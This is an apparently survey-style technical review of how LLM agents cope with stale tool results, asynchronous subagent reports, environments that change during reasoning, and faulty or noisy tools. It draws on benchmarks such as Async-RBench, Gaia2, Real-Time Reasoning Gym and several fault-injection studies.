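### The gap between checking and acting

If the environment changes after an agent checks something and before it acts, the action can be wrong even though the check was right. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) defines one form of it by three times: an agent reads a value at $t_r$, another agent changes it at $t_c$, and the first agent writes at $t_w$, with

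$$t_r < t_c < t_w.$$

Language models leave unusually long gaps between tool actions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a model may reason for seconds or minutes between actions that take milliseconds.

Agents often risk acting on outdated results. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks. In 56 of them, a later call relied on information that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since.

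Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested agents on web pages that changed while the agents were planning. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The agent saw a price of $500, but the price rose to $700 before it clicked. All ten agents in the study failed on changes of this kind. Adding a warning to one agent's prompt made no measurable difference. But when a program watched the page and canceled the click if anything relevant had changed, the same agent avoided every failure in the 14 test cases.

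This program reduced the gap from roughly 10 seconds of planning to 0.13 seconds. If a page changes at random once a minute on average, the chance that it changes within $t$ seconds is $1 - e^{-t/60}$, which is about 15% for 10 seconds and 0.2% for 0.13 seconds.

Even a short gap between a check and the write that follows it can let a harmful change through. In one of their database tests, Zheng, Long and colleagues forced each change to happen in that gap, and 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. Five of the eleven situations tested (also 45.5%) involved a harmful change, so the check had stopped none of them. The figure therefore doesn't indicate how often such errors happen in practice. When the database checked the condition and wrote the data in a single command, no unsafe write got through.

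*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies a similar rule to shared files. Each write must include the version it is based on, and if that version is out of date, the system rejects the write and shows the agent what changed. Having the harness record this version is safer than having the model supply it, because some models in the database study wrote a different number from the one in their prompt. A guard that relied on the model's number allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions.

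An agent can't make every action conditional on the current state of a service. Kubernetes can reject a change to a service if the change is based on an old version of the service's record. But the message telling the team that version 2 is live goes through a separate system, which doesn't track the service's state. The agent can only check the service immediately before sending the message, and correct the message later if necessary.

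Even a perfect check before acting may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues recorded a run in which one agent was repairing services that used a faulty software image while a second agent was creating a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later receive a little live traffic. The second agent read the service's current image, which was still the faulty one, and built the canary from it. About two seconds later, the first agent repaired the service but missed the canary, which hadn't existed when it listed the services to repair. Checking again would not have helped the second agent, because its information was still accurate when it acted, so it needed to learn of the repair afterward. In a run where the harness sent it that update, the agent corrected the canary within 6.4 seconds of the repair.

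### How Async-RBench scores a response

The 200 tasks in Async-RBench contain 621 initial subtasks. Each subagent uses the same model as the main agent but has a separate workspace, so the main agent has to bring any useful files into its own. The main agent gets no indication of whether a result is valid or which work it affects.

For each task, the researchers wrote a list of requirements that only the evaluator can see. It has five parts:

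- $C$, the changes the agent must make
- $R$, the valid work it must keep
- $F$, the changes it must avoid
- $V$, the checks it must carry out
- $O$, the conditions that must hold at the end

Each part receives a score from 0 to 1. The process score $P$ is the average of $C$, $R$, $F$ and $V$, leaving out any that don't apply to the task. The outcome score $Q$ is the score for $O$. Each task has one scored result, so the Dynamic Replanning Score is

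$$\text{DRS} = 100 \times \frac{P + Q}{2}.$$

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal when a late result added requirements for speed and memory use. The agent included them ($C = 1$) and kept the original research goals ($R = 1$), but it never properly checked the revised proposal ($V = 0$). The task had no prohibited changes, so $F$ didn't apply. The final proposal met all the conditions ($Q = 1$). The score is therefore

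$$P = \frac{1 + 1 + 0}{3} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{DRS} = 100 \times \frac{2/3 + 1}{2} \approx 83.3.$$

An agent that does something prohibited and later repairs it can recover the outcome points but not the process points. Task success is a separate measure that requires the agent to meet all the task's goals.

To check the score, Zeng and colleagues wrote reference programs, one for each event, that responded correctly. These programs scored 96.4 to 98.8 when run with three of the agents. When they replayed what each agent would have done without seeing the result, the scores were 3.7 to 16.1. The reference programs knew the requirements in advance, so their scores show that the tasks are solvable but don't indicate how well a capable agent would do.

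### Results by type of event

Nine agents attempted every task three times. Their overall scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows the scores for the eight scenarios, each with 25 tasks.

| Scenario | What the agent should do | Average score | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late result with more authority | Revise work based on provisional information | 29.1 | 16.2–38.7 |
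| Outdated or out-of-order result | Keep the current state | 40.2 | 13.8–53.4 |
| Conflicting results | Decide by the evidence | 31.2 | 20.4–41.5 |
| Duplicate | Avoid repeating actions or rebuilding | 8.6 | 2.7–18.5 |
| Partial result, then the full one | Treat the early result as provisional | 21.3 | 8.5–31.2 |
| Subagent failure | Recover the failed part and keep the rest | 12.2 | 1.7–35.8 |
| Change of scope | Update everything the change affects | 57.5 | 43.8–69.4 |
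| Slow result with limited resources | Choose between waiting, canceling and reassigning | 60.7 | 29.9–85.9 |

Stronger models might do better. The nine models did not include Claude Fable 5, which had the highest score in *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well a main agent manages subagents.

The low score for duplicates doesn't necessarily mean that agents repeated their actions, because the average includes zeros for runs that ended before the duplicate arrived. Such runs may have been common, since a duplicate often arrives when the work it reports is already finished. Zeng and colleagues don't say how many there were, but about 85% of runs would have had to end early for the rest to average 57.5, the score for changes of scope. In a different test, where a write succeeded but the confirmation was lost, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) found that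 the strongest models repeated the write in only 0.5% of cases when told to act exactly once.

Subagents can return unusable work as well as crash. In one run, a subagent assigned to write the delivery part of a restaurant app invented its own sample orders and grouping rules. The main agent rejected this work, kept the results of three other subagents, and wrote the delivery part itself.

Zeng and colleagues also tried telling three agents to keep completed work and rebuild the rest of their plan after every result. Scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the agents made 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. The researchers don't report whether the agents followed the instruction, so it is unclear whether rebuilding was ineffective or rarely happened. The instruction also didn't identify which work a result affected, whereas the notices in CoAgent named the changed object and its new value.

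### One at a time or all together

The same nine agents also attempted the tasks with batched delivery, in which the main agent receives all the results at once after every subagent has finished. They completed 29.7% of tasks on average, compared with 26.0% when results arrived one at a time. Every agent did worse that way, by 1.0 to 6.0 points.

Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Each agent had 600 runs in each mode, so if the runs were independent, the difference between two success rates near 30% would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The gaps for DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.0) and Terra (2.5) are smaller than that. Stronger evidence of a real difference is that all nine agents did worse with results one at a time. If each agent were equally likely to do better in either mode, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because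 the agents attempted the same tasks and their results may be related.

The comparison doesn't test whether subagents should work in parallel, because they did so in both modes. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of delivery timing, because the subagents ran separately in each mode and could give the main agent different reports.

Some of the gap may come from agents stopping too soon. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still had one of the two required sets of plans in its workspace. This ended the run and canceled the subagent before it could deliver the plans. With batched delivery, the agent received both sets and passed. A harness that blocked the final answer while required results were pending might prevent this error, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test one.

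In another task, agents had to recover a database from an encrypted log. When subagents' reports arrived one at a time, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 opened the database before any report arrived and without first decoding the log. They then filled in records from assumptions, leaving one value at 100 instead of 150. With batched delivery, both decoded the log first and succeeded. The reports didn't contain the full answer in either mode, so the agents could have decoded the log without waiting. Zeng and colleagues present these runs as examples of failure and don't claim that the delivery mode caused the failures.

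## Environments that change while the agent is thinking

A tool result can become outdated because the tool was slow, because another agent changed something, or because the environment changed while the model was reasoning about the result. If the environment doesn't pause during inference, success depends on when a decision arrives as well as how good it is, so inference latency is part of the task. More reasoning can improve a decision but make it arrive too late.

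### The two loops

In pseudocode, the synchronous and real-time loops differ by only a few lines:

```
SYNCHRONOUS LOOP                    REAL-TIME LOOP

repeat until the task ends:         repeat until the task ends:
    let the model think                 let the model think
    wait until it gives an action       wait for one interval

if an action is ready:

use it

otherwise:

use the empty action
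    apply the action                    apply the action
    move to the next state              move to the next state
```

The interval can be measured in seconds or generated tokens. If it is 400 tokens and the model writes 900 before choosing an action, two intervals end without a choice, and the environment applies the empty action each time. The model's action takes effect at the end of the third interval, but the model may have based it on a state that is two updates old. The agent causes this delay itself and can shorten it by thinking less.

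An empty action can do harm. In Wen and colleagues' version of Snake, the snake keeps moving in the same direction, which may take it into a wall. In their cooking game, the player just stands still. An agent that manages a web service also does nothing while it reasons, even if a colleague changes something in the meantime.

### Gaia2's timed tasks

Gaia2 tests agents on everyday work in a simulated smartphone. The phone has twelve apps, including email, chat, a calendar, shopping and taxi booking, and the agent has 101 tools for using them. Human annotators wrote 800 tasks in five groups of 160, and Froger and colleagues made another 320 by altering some of these. One of the five groups, called Time, consists of tasks in which the agent has to act at the right moment. They come in four kinds:

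| | Once | Repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| At a set time | Send Jo a reminder in two minutes if she hasn't replied | Delete new emails every minute for four minutes |
| After an event | Buy a pair of shoes as soon as the right size is available for under $100 | For two minutes, delete each email that mentions "Black Friday" as it arrives |

The environment also produces distracting events that resemble the ones the agent is waiting for.

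Under Gaia2's timing rules, an agent that should buy the shoes at once has 27 seconds to do it. The agent makes one tool call per response, so if the purchase takes three calls, it has an average of nine seconds for each response, and less if it is busy with something else when the notification arrives.

The table compares scores on the Time tasks with scores on the Execution tasks, which require long sequences of changes but don't test timing. GPT-5 appears at three reasoning settings.

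| Model | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 got better at Execution tasks and worse at Time tasks. At its highest reasoning setting, it had the best Execution score of any model tested, but it failed every Time task in all three runs.

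More reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.5% on Time with extended thinking, slightly more than without it. Froger and colleagues found that the thinking version wrote more per step but took fewer steps, which may have offset the extra time.

### Removing the generation time

In Gaia2's instant mode, each action takes one second on the simulated clock, however long the model took to produce it. On the Time tasks, GPT-5 (high)'s score rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, which put GPT-5 ahead. These gains are an estimate of how much each model's slowness had lowered its score.

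Even in instant mode, GPT-5 (high) failed about two-thirds of the tasks. The comparison doesn't explain these failures, which could come from waiting for the wrong length of time, reacting to a distracting event, or making a mistake unrelated to timing.

Some tasks also require several actions at almost the same moment, which is hard for an agent that makes one call at a time, so Froger and colleagues let three models, one at two reasoning settings, make calls in parallel. GPT-5 (low) finished the Time tasks 207 seconds sooner on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. The other scores rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The one-call limit doesn't seem to be the main problem, but this experiment included generation time, so parallel calls might help more if the model were faster.

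Instant mode also shows only what a model could do if it responded almost immediately, not how much it would gain from a server twice as fast. The normal score depends on hosting speed, so the 0.0% for GPT-5 (high) reflects the speed its provider offered in September 2025. Faster hardware could raise that score even if the model's decisions were no better.

### Timed scores from 2026

There are few published scores for newer models on these tasks. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists no submission later than September 2025, and its best Time score is still 8.5%, from Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual version of the benchmark, leaves out the Time tasks and two other groups of tasks because agents were still furthest from solving all three, even in English.

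*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on a smaller set of 32 Time tasks. A single agent completed seven tasks (21.9%) with DeepSeek-V3.2, eight (25.0%) with Gemini 3 Flash and nine (28.1%) with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At the 8.5% success rate of the 2025 leader, an agent would complete about three. The scores are comparable only if both groups counted generation time the same way, since removing it alone raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score to 26.7%. Neither Gemini 3 Flash nor the two DeepSeek models were leading models in October 2026, so stronger agents may do better.

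Feng and colleagues also tested five existing systems in which a main agent delegates work to subagents. All five scored lower than the single agent on the Time tasks with each of the three models. With DeepSeek-V3.2, two of them had higher average scores than the single agent across four groups of tasks, so those two weren't simply worse overall. Delegation adds messages and responses, which may have used up the available time.

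The researchers' own system lets a subagent pause and ask the main agent for new instructions or tools. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 25.0% to 37.5%, but made no difference with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and helped DeepSeek-V3.2 complete only one more task. With 32 tasks, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so even the largest gain could be due to chance.

### A fast model and a slow model side by side

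When long reasoning makes an agent late and short reasoning makes it careless, one remedy is to run both kinds of reasoning at once. Wen and colleagues tested this in Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that keep running while the model generates text. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, food disappears after a while, and the snake can trap itself by chasing food without planning ahead. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a partner who acts independently.

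The researchers first tried two simple designs. A reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose a move in every interval. A planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The agent reasoned for as many intervals as it needed and then carried out a plan of several moves.

AgileThinker runs a fast model and a slow model in parallel. The slow model reasons without interruption about the state it saw when it began. Near the end of each interval, the fast model reads the current state and whatever the slow model has written so far, then chooses a move. In one game of Snake, the fast model running alone went for the nearest food and trapped itself. When the slow model ran alone, it detected the trap but was still reasoning about an old position. When the two ran together, the fast model used the slow model's reasoning and headed for safer food.

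The table shows scores at medium difficulty, averaged over the three games. A score of 1 is the best result that any agent achieved.

| Tokens per interval | Fast model alone | Slow model alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The fast model's score didn't change because its answers always fit into the interval. The slow model was the best choice when it had plenty of time, but it lost most of its score when the interval shrank from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens. Cutting its reasoning short didn't help. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 0.01 because it usually ran out before choosing a move.

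Running two models helps most when a game is both hard and fast. With 8,000 tokens per interval, the fast model alone scored 0.89 on easy games, about the same as AgileThinker's 0.88. On hard games, the fast model scored 0.15 and AgileThinker scored 0.50.

AgileThinker's advantage can disappear under extreme time pressure. In a later test on hard games with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4,000 tokens per interval, the fast mode alone scored slightly higher than AgileThinker in Freeway (0.47 to 0.45) and clearly higher in Overcooked (0.52 to 0.45).

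AgileThinker also generates more text in each interval than either model alone, which could explain its advantage. To test this, Wen and colleagues made the two models take turns, so that they generated no more text in total than a single model would. AgileThinker then scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, compared with 0.84, 0.54 and 0.92 when the models ran in parallel. It still outperformed both single models in every game, so most of its advantage comes from the division of labor.

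These games are slow by human standards. Even the fastest setting gave the agent 4,000 tokens per move, which take about three minutes to generate at the speed the researchers measured on DeepSeek's servers. When they also ran the games on a real clock with six minutes per move, AgileThinker scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 in the three games, again ahead of both single models.

### Training one model to budget its thinking

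The designer of AgileThinker has to decide in advance how much of each interval the fast model gets. The best amount was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. Schneider and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a single model to decide when to stop reasoning and act. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, on the games Frogger and Snake.

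Each game had four tasks. The model practiced on three, and the fourth appeared only in the final test. In Frogger's fourth task, the frog has to cross the road and return to its starting square. In Snake's fourth task, the snake has to eat five numbered pieces of food in order.

The researchers changed the usual training in three ways:

- **Real-time data.** The model practiced in the real-time loop, so reasoning for too long could cost it the game.
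- **Observations during reasoning.** The program added each new state to the model's context as soon as it occurred, even if the model was in the middle of reasoning. The model could then change its mind if, for example, a car had moved into its path.
- **Gradually rising pressure.** Training began with intervals of 1,600 tokens, which became shorter every 40 training steps.

The length of the interval at step $n$ of the 640 training steps was

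$$\Delta_n = 1600\,\rho^{\lfloor n/40 \rfloor}, \qquad \rho = \left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{end}}}{1600}\right)^{40/640},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{end}}$ is the final interval and $\lfloor n/40 \rfloor$ is the number of completed 40-step stages. For a final interval of 50 tokens, $\rho$ is about 0.805, so each stage was roughly a fifth shorter than the one before.

The researchers added the changes one at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows the average reward in Snake, where 1 is a perfect result. An interval of 50 tokens was the highest pressure they tested.

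| Training | Trained tasks, 200 tokens | Trained tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + real-time data | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| + gradually rising pressure | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

At the highest pressure, real-time data made the largest difference, raising the reward on the trained tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. New observations during reasoning helped much more at 200 tokens than at 50, perhaps because a very short interval leaves little room to reconsider. Gradually increasing the pressure raised the reward on the trained tasks from 0.60 to 0.85 but on the new task only from 0.57 to 0.60, so some of what the model learned under pressure may have been specific to the tasks it practiced. The contribution of each change might also depend on the order in which the changes were added.

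In the new Frogger task with 50 tokens per interval, the model with synchronous training lost every game by acting too late. A model trained with its reasoning cut off at the end of each interval always acted in time, but it lost 75.8% of its games through bad moves. The model with all three changes won 69.3% of its games, losing 19.0% by acting too late and 11.7% through bad moves.

### Comparing the two remedies

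Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker on their games. When the interval fell from 400 to 50 tokens, AgileThinker lost 60% of its reward on the trained tasks, while their own model lost 18%. This is good evidence for training under time pressure, but weaker evidence that one model is better than two. Both parts of AgileThinker came from the synchronously trained model, so neither had been trained in real time. The intervals were also at least ten times shorter than the shortest Wen and colleagues had used. A fairer comparison would train the two-model system in real time as well.

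For now, the choice depends partly on what a developer can control. AgileThinker works with existing models without additional training, but its fast model has to read the slow model's unfinished reasoning, which major commercial providers didn't make available when Wen and colleagues ran their tests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they could pass on only the finished answer. In Freeway, with 4,000 tokens per interval, this scored 0.26, compared with 0.05 for the slow mode alone, but it gave no benefit at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

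Training a single model avoids the fixed division of time and lets the model think longer in some situations than in others. But it requires access to the model's weights and a simulator with adjustable speed. Adding observations during reasoning also requires inference software that can insert text while the model is generating.

The two approaches could be combined, for example by training the fast model in real time and letting it decide when to wait for the slow one. After their Gaia2 tests, Froger and colleagues similarly recommend that agents use quick, shallow reasoning for routine steps and deeper reasoning only where a step needs it.

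### From small games to office and server work

The games support the claim that an agent can make good decisions in a paused environment and still fail in a moving one. The same thing happened outside games, to GPT-5 (high) in Gaia2 and to Jiang and colleagues' web agents, which bought tickets after the price had risen. How much a slow model loses, however, depends on how often the environment changes and how much harm a late action does.

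In Frogger with 50 tokens per interval, the cars move six times while the model writes 300 tokens. Office and server environments are usually quieter. Suppose a colleague changes a web service at random times, once an hour on average. The chance of a change during a 30-second response is

$$1 - e^{-30/3600} \approx 0.8\%.$$

A slow model would rarely meet such a change, although a single one could do serious harm. In office work, doing nothing is also often safe, whereas in Snake it can end the game within a few moves. Training on games could therefore make a model hurry when it would do better to think. Schneider and colleagues' model learned to adjust its reasoning to the situation, which might reduce this risk, but they tested it only in games.

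In a game, the agent sees the whole board after every update, but an agent that manages a service sees only the notifications it receives and the results of its own queries, so it may not know that it needs to hurry. Giving such an agent new observations while it reasons would help only if something was monitoring the service and reporting changes.

Gaia2 is closer to office work, since its agents use email, calendars and shopping apps and rely on notifications. But its Time tasks last at most five minutes and allow about 30 seconds for each timed action, so they represent only the urgent part of an assistant's work. If a user wants a reply sent by the end of the day, a model can reason for several minutes and still have enough time.

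Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their results extend beyond one small model and two-dimensional games with simple moves. They also point out that a developer can't slow down the physical world for the early stages of training. A developer could, however, run a simulated service slowly at first and then speed it up. For example, She and colleagues already simulate Kubernetes operations. The model would still need practice with coworkers' unexpected changes and with the rare operations that take far longer than usual.

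## Tool results that are missing, wrong or incomplete

A tool result can mislead an agent even if it arrives immediately and the environment hasn't changed. The tool may fail, leave something out or return false information. Researchers study this through fault injection, deliberately making tools fail in chosen ways and at chosen rates. Results differ across their benchmarks on how much harm faults do, largely because the benchmarks inject different faults.

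### Six kinds of noise

The table lists kinds of noise from easiest to hardest to notice. In each row, the agent has asked which version each of three copies of a web service is running. Two copies run version 2 and one still runs version 1.

| Kind | What the agent reads | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | "Status service unavailable" | The message itself |
| Empty result | A list with no copies in it | Knowing that the service is running |
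| Truncated result | Two copies, both on version 2 | Knowing that there should be three |
| Changed format | Three copies, with the version under an unfamiliar field name | The tool's documentation |
| Irrelevant event | A notice that a different service has finished updating | The name of the service |
| Plausible but false content | Three copies, all on version 2 | A second source, such as a direct request to each copy |

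The order is only approximate. A truncated result may end with a note that more data follows, and an error message may give the wrong cause. An empty list may be correct if somebody has shut the service down.

Gaia2's Noise tasks combine several kinds of noise, including tool failures and irrelevant events, so a single score doesn't show which kind caused an agent to fail.

### Why silent faults need a different skill

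An explicit error shows that the call failed. The agent can then try again, look for another tool or tell the user that the task can't be done.

When a tool fails silently, the agent has to suspect a problem before it can respond to it. To do that, it needs some idea of what the result should look like, and often a second source to compare it with. Repeating the call won't help if the tool gives the same wrong answer every time. Checking every result against a second source would roughly double the number of calls.

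*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which models often detected silent tool errors but then failed to recover from them.

### Finding a backup after an explicit error

Wang, Hager and colleagues tested recovery from the most visible kind of fault. Their benchmark has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for querying them, which the agent finds with a search tool. Every question has at least two solutions that use different functions. When the agent first tries a function that would solve the problem, the environment can disable it and return a message that the function is unavailable and the agent should try another. The function stays unavailable, so retrying it can't help.

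Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions correctly without these failures and 41.1% with them. GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 38.4%. The five models in the main test lost between 36.5% and 44.9% of their original accuracy.

Finding a replacement was much of the difficulty. In 53% to 66% of failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen2.5 72B received only the three functions relevant to each question and did not have to search, disabling one of them reduced its accuracy only slightly. The model could evidently follow the error message when it could already see an alternative.

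In another test, the researchers removed every useful function, so the right response was to give up. Llama 3.3 often did so before using up its turns, but Qwen2.5 usually kept trying.

### A mixture of faults that leaves tasks solvable

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with five kinds of tool noise: failed calls, incomplete responses, factual errors, misleading content and redundant information. Separate runs added user noise, such as contradictory instructions. A language model wrote the noise. The researchers tuned its prompt to disrupt a reference agent as much as possible while leaving each task solvable, then used the same prompt for all the models.

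The paper reports an average accuracy drop of 20.8%. This is a relative loss, not a fall of 20.8 percentage points, because the paper defines robustness as relative change. On VitaBench, a benchmark of everyday services such as food delivery, it reports an average loss of 24.1%, although no model lost more than 15 percentage points.

The headline figure also appears to combine tool noise with user noise. The table shows success rates averaged over the 25 model configurations in the published results. "Search" refers to two sets of questions that require facts from several documents.

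| Tasks | No noise | User noise | Tool noise | Relative loss from tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% | 34% |
| VitaBench | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 23% |
| Search | 36.4% | not tested | 29.2% | 20% |

On τ²-bench, tool noise reduced the models' successes by about a third and user noise by about a ninth. The reported loss for that benchmark, 21.2%, lies between the two, so 20.8% is too low an estimate of the loss from faulty tools alone.

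Failed calls did the most harm of the five kinds, while incomplete and redundant results did much less. So visible faults can do more harm than silent ones. An agent can often find what it needs in a cluttered or partial result, but a failed call gives it nothing. Every failure also lowers the success rate by the same amount, even though an agent that confidently reports something false may do more damage than one that admits it couldn't finish.

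Noise in the middle of a task hurt most models more than noise at the beginning or end. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that models reason more cautiously at first and have fewer choices left at the end.

### Faults modeled on bug reports

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on problems people had reported with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public code repositories and used a language model to sort them by the kind of failure and how long it lasted.

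Most threads described no failure. The researchers used 13,824 that did, of which 71.2% concerned explicit errors, 19.1% silent errors in the content, and 9.7% slow or missing responses. In 91.3% of the threads used, the fault was permanent, meaning it would recur on every call until somebody fixed it.

The researchers injected faults in these proportions into 25 tasks and ran them with two open models and three agent frameworks. Another language model scored task completion, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework, so the faults usually led to a poor answer rather than a crash.

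This loss is so large partly because the test was severe. The program selected a fault when the agent made its first tool call, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to any tool. A permanent explicit error therefore left the agent with no working tools. *Hell or High Water* always provided a second route, but here the agent's best option was often to answer from memory or say that its tools had failed.

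The scoring sometimes favored answers from memory. In one run, an agent converted units without calling any tool, so it never encountered a fault, and it received 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. In another, an agent said it couldn't use the map search and offered to try a different approach, and it scored zero.

Runs in which a tool permanently and silently returned wrong content averaged 7.5 faulty results, compared with 4.2 in runs with permanent explicit errors. This is probably because the agents mistook the wrong content for real data and carried on.

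### What retries do to scores

If a fault is temporary, the score depends heavily on whether the agent may try again. When each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, a call and its $k$ retries all fail with probability

$$p^{k+1}.$$

Tool-failure rates in the Proactive Agent Research Environment, which tests proactive assistants, range from 10% to 40%. If attempts fail independently at a rate of 10%, two retries reduce the chance that a call fails on every attempt from 10% to 0.1%, and the chance that this happens at least once in a 20-call task from 88% to 2%. At a rate of 40%, the chance of at least one such failure in the task is still 73% with two retries. A benchmark with a low rate of independent failures may therefore measure little more than whether the agent retries.

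Gupta (2025) mostly tested this kind of temporary fault in *ReliabilityBench*. The benchmark defines faults such as timeouts, dropped connections, rate limits (a service refuses requests because it has received too many), partial and empty responses, changed formats and outdated data. In its light setting, 5% to 10% of calls fail, compared with 15% to 20% in the medium setting and 25% to 30% in the heavy one. Gupta ran only the medium setting and a version without faults, on 20 tasks with two trials each.

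At the medium setting, agents passed 98.75% of runs when the only faults were timeouts, 97.5% when they were partial responses and 93.75% when they were rate limits. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst differ by only four runs, which could be chance. Such high rates are expected if failures are independent, because when 17.5% of attempts fail, three in a row fail only 0.5% of the time.

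Rate limits may be harder for agents to handle than timeouts, because an immediate retry can hit the same limit. Gupta found that agents sometimes abandoned the task after such an error.

Retrying doesn't help when a fault is permanent, and agents seem bad at recognizing permanent faults. Iannillo and colleagues found that an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row in 38 of the 450 runs with faults, and one agent retried 12 times. In the reasoning they examined, the model never distinguished permanent errors from temporary ones. It usually treated the error as a mistake in its call, then changed a detail or tried a similar tool.

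All these calculations assume that a retry is harmless. If the call changes something, the agent also has to know whether the first attempt took effect.

### One step at a time or a whole plan

Some agents read each tool result before choosing the next call, while others write a complete plan and revise it only when something fails. The first kind might seem better suited to unreliable tools because it considers every result.

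In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared the two with four models on five sets of questions about databases and Wikipedia. To make the tools return more empty results, they required exact names for database fields or limited each search to a single document. The agents could retry up to eight times.

The whole-plan agents coped at least as well, losing less accuracy or gaining more in 13 of the 20 comparisons, although most differences were small. The largest difference was on the Wikipedia questions, where Gemini 3 Flash lost 19.0 percentage points working step by step and 6.5 with a whole plan. The step-by-step agent repeated an identical call in 66.9% of these tasks, and the whole-plan agent in 13.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that rewriting the rest of the plan makes the model reconsider its approach, whereas a model choosing only the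 next call may repeat the same one. The step-by-step agents also used two to three times as many tokens.

The MCP experiment suggests the opposite. The framework that planned several calls at once lost 0.93 more points on the ten-point scale than LangChain, which works step by step. The evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.048 before any correction for multiple comparisons. The planning framework also made many more calls and met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain.

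Another explanation is the type of fault. After a failed call, the planning framework switched to a different tool 68% of the time, while LangChain stopped and gave an answer 44% of the time. Switching tools does not help if a permanent fault affects every tool. In Otani and colleagues' experiments, a reworded query could succeed, so a new plan could help.

Their finding probably doesn't extend to silent faults, because the whole-plan agent revised its plan only when a call failed. A false but plausible tool result wouldn't trigger a revision. A step-by-step agent would at least read the result before making its next call, though it might not notice the error.

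Gupta compared two step-by-step designs. ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion, which adds reflection after failures, recovered from 35 of 52. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the extra reflection helps.

### Do larger models cope better?

A larger model may score higher when tools fail because it also scores higher when they work. Researchers therefore compare the share of its fault-free score that each model keeps. Within a model family, size seems to make little difference to this share. Wang, Hager and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen2.5, and found that larger models were generally more accurate but not more resilient. Iannillo and colleagues found no detectable difference between gpt-oss models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, but their estimate was imprecise,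 so size could still have a modest effect in either direction. Greater ability may also be of little use to an agent whose tools are all broken.

Losses vary more between models from different families. Under tool noise on τ²-bench, o3 lost 19% of its score, GPT-5.2 lost 25% and GPT-4.1 lost 46%. The o3 result is notable because Wang, Chen and colleagues name o3 as an example of the reference agent for tuning the noise. The models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that size made some of them more robust.

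Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They found that reasoning models sometimes treated false content as an important clue and built elaborate explanations around it. Their scores for tool noise are more mixed. On τ²-bench, six of the eight models tested with and without extended reasoning lost a smaller share of their score with reasoning. On the search questions, however, Qwen3-Max lost 33% of its score with reasoning and 23% without.

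The studies seem to disagree less once their faults are set side by side:

| Study | Typical fault | Way around it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | A temporary error on some calls | Try again | 94% to 99% of runs still passed |
| Otani and colleagues | An empty result | Reword the query | Mostly under 5 percentage points lost |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Failed calls and altered content | Always exists, but varies | 20% to 34% of the score lost |
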